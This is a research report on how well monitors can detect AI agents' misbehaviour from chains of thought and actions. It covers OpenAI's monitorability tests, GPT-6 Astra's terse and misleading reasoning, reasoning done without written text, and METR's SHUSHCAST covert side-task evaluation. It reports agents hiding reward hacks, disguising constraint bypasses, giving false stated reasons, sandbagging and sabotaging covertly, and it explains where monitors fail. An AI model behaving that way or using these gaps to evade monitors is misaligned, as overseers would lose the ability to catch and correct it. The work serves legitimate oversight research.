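The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without the property that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 90% of runs with the property and 1% of runs without it has a TPR × TNR score of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. A monitor that flags every run scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

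Intervention tests need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Let p₁ be how often it gives that answer with the hint and p₀ how often without. The share of hinted answers that must be due to the hint is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 20%, R is two thirds. The monitor then needs to flag only two thirds of the hinted answers to get a corrected TPR of 1, so one that flags half of them gets 0.5 ÷ 2/3 = 0.75. Yan and Hewitt used this version of the score in their experiments with flawed training rewards, treating the reward as the intervention. The average score was 0.13, which is worse than random flagging.

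### Reasoning length, training and model size

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Extra reasoning time also helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Monitors did well overall, but very badly on a test of whether models' reasoning reveals that they are flattering the user.

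Reinforcement learning had little effect on monitorability in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Two runs are limited evidence, and OpenAI warns that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computing power and slightly lowers capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well.

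Overseers can also get more text by questioning the model afterward. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This improved monitoring most when the model had originally reasoned little. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their answers.

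OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on these tests, Astra's ch
of thought was less monitorable than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. This was mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, which left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the gap closed, especially for long ones.

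On two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that came with a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. The added information changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. In an impossible coding task, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint.

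Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of this gain was real, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned the information that had influenced them. But a monitor that saw everything did worse overall, so the clearer actions did not make up for the missing reasoning. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be obvious without a chain of thought, but it is much less confident about deliberate underperformance that looks like an honest mistake. Its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

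Short reasoning does not always make a model harder to monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the public part of OpenAI's tests on DiffusionGemma and the corresponding ordinary Gemma model. DiffusionGemma wrote less on every test but was about as easy to monitor. However, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public outcome test, so the comparison doesn't cover that kind of misbehaviour.

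### Influences that shape the text without appearing in it

Even when a model needs its chain of thought, the text can leave out something that affected the answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis.

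They used the formula for R above. If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. They counted only cases where the model was right less than 1% of the time without a chain of thought, to exclude those where it could already answer correctly before it started writing.

Sex influenced at least 19% of the remaining correct answers, and a note about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either fact as a reason. In a follow-up, the researchers let the model finish reasoning without the fact and added it just before the answer. Adding it this late produced only about 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note. Most of the influence must therefore have come from the facts changing the course of the written reasoning.

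The models in the study had at most 31 billion parameters, and the tasks were harmless. A model could also get a perfect score by describing every fact as influential. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring becomes reliable when a model has to use many consecutive steps for what the monitor is looking for. A plan to sabotage a project might need that many steps, but a slight preference for one kind of candidate in a search probably would not, even though it could matter a great deal over thousands of candidates.

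### Legibility and coverage

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether a person could follow a chain of thought, rather than testing a monitor. A language model grades each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether the user can understand it, and on coverage, which is whether it contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. The two scores can differ because a text may contain all the reasoning but be in the wrong language, or be clearly written but skip the main calculation.

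The researchers graded only hard tasks, because on easy ones the text may just justify an answer the model already had. They also graded only correct answers, because a model may write confused text simply because it can't solve the problem. On the remaining answers, five models from 2025 scored 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. When the researchers deliberately scrambled the text or removed steps, the grades fell, as expected.

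These measures suit derivations better than searches. On the remainder puzzle from the start of this report, a chain of thought that tried every number up to 23 would presumably get full marks, since a reader could follow it to the same answer, but the reader wouldn't learn from it that the next solution is 128. In multiple-choice tests, a model gets full marks for coverage when it openly labels its answer a guess. This is reasonable for a measure of transparency, but a high score doesn't imply that the text contains a reason for the answer.

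Good scores for older models may not carry over to newer ones. In tests that OpenAI reports in the system card, AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than its predecessors', with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

### Answers without written reasoning

If models need text only for long reasoning, it matters how much reasoning they can do without text. Ward, Gould and Woodruff summarise the 2026 study "Think Fast" in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks with over 30,000 questions, and the models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

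For each question, the researchers measured or estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against human time and found where it crossed 50%. For GPT-5.5, that was about three minutes. This time horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. They also counted the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve a question. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

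Continuing the trend would have given a no-CoT time horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra probably reached about the 2030 level in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ran 37 of the benchmarks and estimated Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a possible range of eight minutes to an hour. On the old trend, going from three minutes to 15 to 40 minutes would have taken about two and a half to four years.

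The estimate for Astra is shaky because the model answered nearly everything correctly on ten benchmarks and the curve no longer fitted well. To correct for the lack of harder tasks, the analysis added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on the assumption that Astra would fail all of them. This cut the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. One commenter saw no good reason to assume complete failure and would conclude only that the horizon was above eight minutes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 is also very wide, from under a minute to about an hour.

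In a separate AISI comparison on competition mathematics, the figures were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tried to avoid that problem by inventing new questions. In one of them, the model has to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport in Belgrade. Subramani then made the question longer by describing the city less directly:

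| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra correct | GPT-5.6 Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row has only 20 or 50 attempts per model, so the difference between 70% and 62% may be due to chance. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five linked steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. A person who knew the facts could answer the longest version in under two minutes, so a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes doesn't apply to every kind of question.

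Subramani suspects that Astra does better because its design passes information through some layers more than once. If so, such models could do more reasoning without text than the transformer argument suggests. Subramani says OpenAI instead attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

### Whether short steps can add up to long work

An agent with a three-minute horizon can still do long jobs by taking many short steps, if something checks each one. Suppose eight hours of human work splits into 160 three-minute steps, and each try at a step has an independent 50% chance of success without any written reasoning. If nothing checks the steps, the chance of getting even the first ten right is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If a perfect verifier checks every try and the agent retries after each failure, it needs an average of two tries per step, or 320 in all.

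Even a small verifier error rate matters over 160 steps. With a false pass rate of 1%, the chance that all 160 accepted steps are right is only about 20%.

So a loop of short steps could do long work without written reasoning, but only if the task splits into short steps with a very good check for each. Retrying doesn't help with steps the agent always gets wrong. If a person or the scaffold divides up the task, an overseer can read the plan. If the agent does it and the planning takes more than a few minutes' thought, it would probably have to write some of the plan down.

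Such a loop would still leave a record, because later steps need earlier results, which the agent has to keep in files, messages or tool results. An overseer could see what the agent did and which checks it passed, but might not learn why it chose one step over another. Not knowing why hardly matters for a task like converting a file to another format, but it matters much more if every step looks harmless and only the combination does damage.

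GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that in some settings AI agents can already complete long tasks with little private reasoning. The score doesn't show how well a monitor could have followed the games.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes of hidden reasoning might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it would suffice for complex, long-term plans, such as colluding with other copies of the model. A commenter on the Astra estimate objects that an agent can repeat such short thoughts throughout a long task. Another commenter replies that even 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning if companies monitor their models competently.

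The main question is whether unwritten thoughts can build on each other. If the transformer argument holds, a model can't base a long further chain of reasoning on a conclusion it never writes down. It would have to reach that conclusion again at each step. It might well do so, since it would be reading much the same context each time, but it would have difficulty developing a complicated plan this way.

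### Monitors on long records

A monitor can miss the important part even when an agent writes a great deal. In January 2026 METR reported early results from an evaluation called SHUSHCAST, in which an agent does an ordinary software or research task and also tries to do a side task without the monitor detecting it. The evaluation had six main tasks, which would take a person from two minutes to eight hours, and nine side tasks, such as installing a package with a known security flaw. METR told the monitor only about the main task, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

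| Agent | Caught without its reasoning | Caught with its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are averages over several monitors, for runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR corrected them in July 2026, and the gain for GPT-5 is now 28 percentage points instead of more than 50. The gain for Claude may be smaller because the monitors had only summaries of its reasoning, or because its actions were already fairly easy to catch. The two rows cover different sets of runs, so they don't show which agent is easier to monitor.

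Some monitors missed the odd behaviour entirely. GPT-4o missed an agent that stopped in the middle of a machine-learning exercise to solve an unrelated combinatorics problem, and METR found such misses more common on longer tasks. Often, though, a monitor detected the odd behaviour but wrongly classified it as part of the main task. Some runs were also too long for older monitors. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't fit 23% of the runs into its context, and METR counted those as not suspicious. Including the agent's reasoning made this problem worse by lengthening the transcripts.

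With so few tasks, METR found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easy it is to monitor. The 5% threshold was also noisy because it depended on about six of 120 innocent runs.

Other researchers have found that monitors often do better with less material. They tested eight combinations of monitor and simulated work setting, and in seven of them some form of filtering beat showing the monitor the full reasoning and actions. But monitors that saw only actions, with all the reasoning filtered out, came last in five combinations and first in none.

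In the best method overall, one model read everything and picked out suspicious excerpts, and a second judged the case from those excerpts and a description of the main task. On short programming problems, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the next-best method, at a 1% false-alarm rate. With a stronger second model, the gain was 31.5 points. This takes fairly little compute, because the stronger model reads only the excerpts.

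The likely reason is that agents wrote so openly about their side tasks that monitors treated them as user requests. The second model saw less of the agent's justification, so it could more easily detect that the user had not requested these tasks. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation also tended to adopt the agent's point of view. But the method did worse in a setting with longer tasks, where the first model often accepted the agent's justification and left out the most incriminating passages.

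In the same experiments, more reasoning did not always make monitoring easier. On subtle sabotage, a monitor that read only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text caught 61.7% of cases with the model's reasoning mode off and 20.0% with it on, even though turning it on made the transcripts about ten times longer. With the best monitor for each, the reasoning version was easier to catch. The extra text contained useful evidence, but the monitor could not reliably find it without help.

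These transcripts each had at most about 40,000 tokens, while many of the Hugging Face transcripts had millions. An outside monitor may also have incomplete records. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated security tasks.

### When bad runs are rare

The monitor in the earlier examples detects 90% of bad runs and falsely flags 1% of the others. If 5 of 10,000 runs involve serious misbehaviour, it will raise about 4.5 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms will be correct. Its g-mean² is still 0.89, because that score doesn't depend on how common bad runs are. The score therefore can't be used to estimate how much work the alarms will create.

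Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last 10% of bad runs:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 runs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 90% of bad runs at every false-alarm rate, but in practice a stricter threshold would miss more of them. The first row uses the false-alarm rate from METR's experiment, so the detection rates in that experiment would be of little use for rare misbehaviour without a second check.

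Five in 10,000 is a realistic figure for a current model. OpenAI had Astra redo the last part of 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, using simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour. Even if all 34 were false alarms, the monitor's false-alarm rate for serious misbehaviour would be only about 0.06%. It flagged another 13.6% of runs for milder problems, such as overstating success. People would have to read more than 7,000 runs to check all of those.

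Search makes this harder because it multiplies the number of runs. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a search of 1,000 harmless runs produces ten false alarms on average, and the chance of getting none is about 0.004%. An overseer who rejected every search with an alarm would reject nearly all of them. Monitoring only the winning run avoids this but misses any harm the other 999 did.

### The missing experiment

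No published experiment seems to vary both how much an agent searches and how much it reasons on the same tasks, and then measure how well a monitor does. Several studies do part of this. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) varied agents' reasoning effort and found that more reasoning led to fewer failed searches. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing an average of 3.4 of five tasks to completing all five. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared separate attempts with attempts made one after another, and found that separate attempts did better mainly because they explored more solutions. Both studies measured performance, and *ScrambleToolBench* also measured cost, but neither measured what an overseer could detect.

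Yan and Hewitt came closest, because their models learned hacks through trial and error during training and rarely revealed them in their chains of thought. But the models had already learned the hacks by the time the monitor read those chains, so they were no longer searching for them.

The claim that search makes agents harder to monitor is therefore an inference from two findings: chains of thought reveal less when they leave out the relevant reasoning, and models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. It is also plausible that search makes agents easier to monitor, because it leaves many actions and test results, which a monitor might find easier to judge than a long argument.

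A direct test could give one model the same tasks under two conditions: many brief attempts with a test suite, or one long attempt with few tests. Some of the tasks would have to be impossible to pass without breaking a rule. The experimenters would compare monitors that see the chain of thought, the actions or both, at the same false-alarm rate per task. They would also have to control for record length, since a thousand brief attempts can contain more text than one long attempt.
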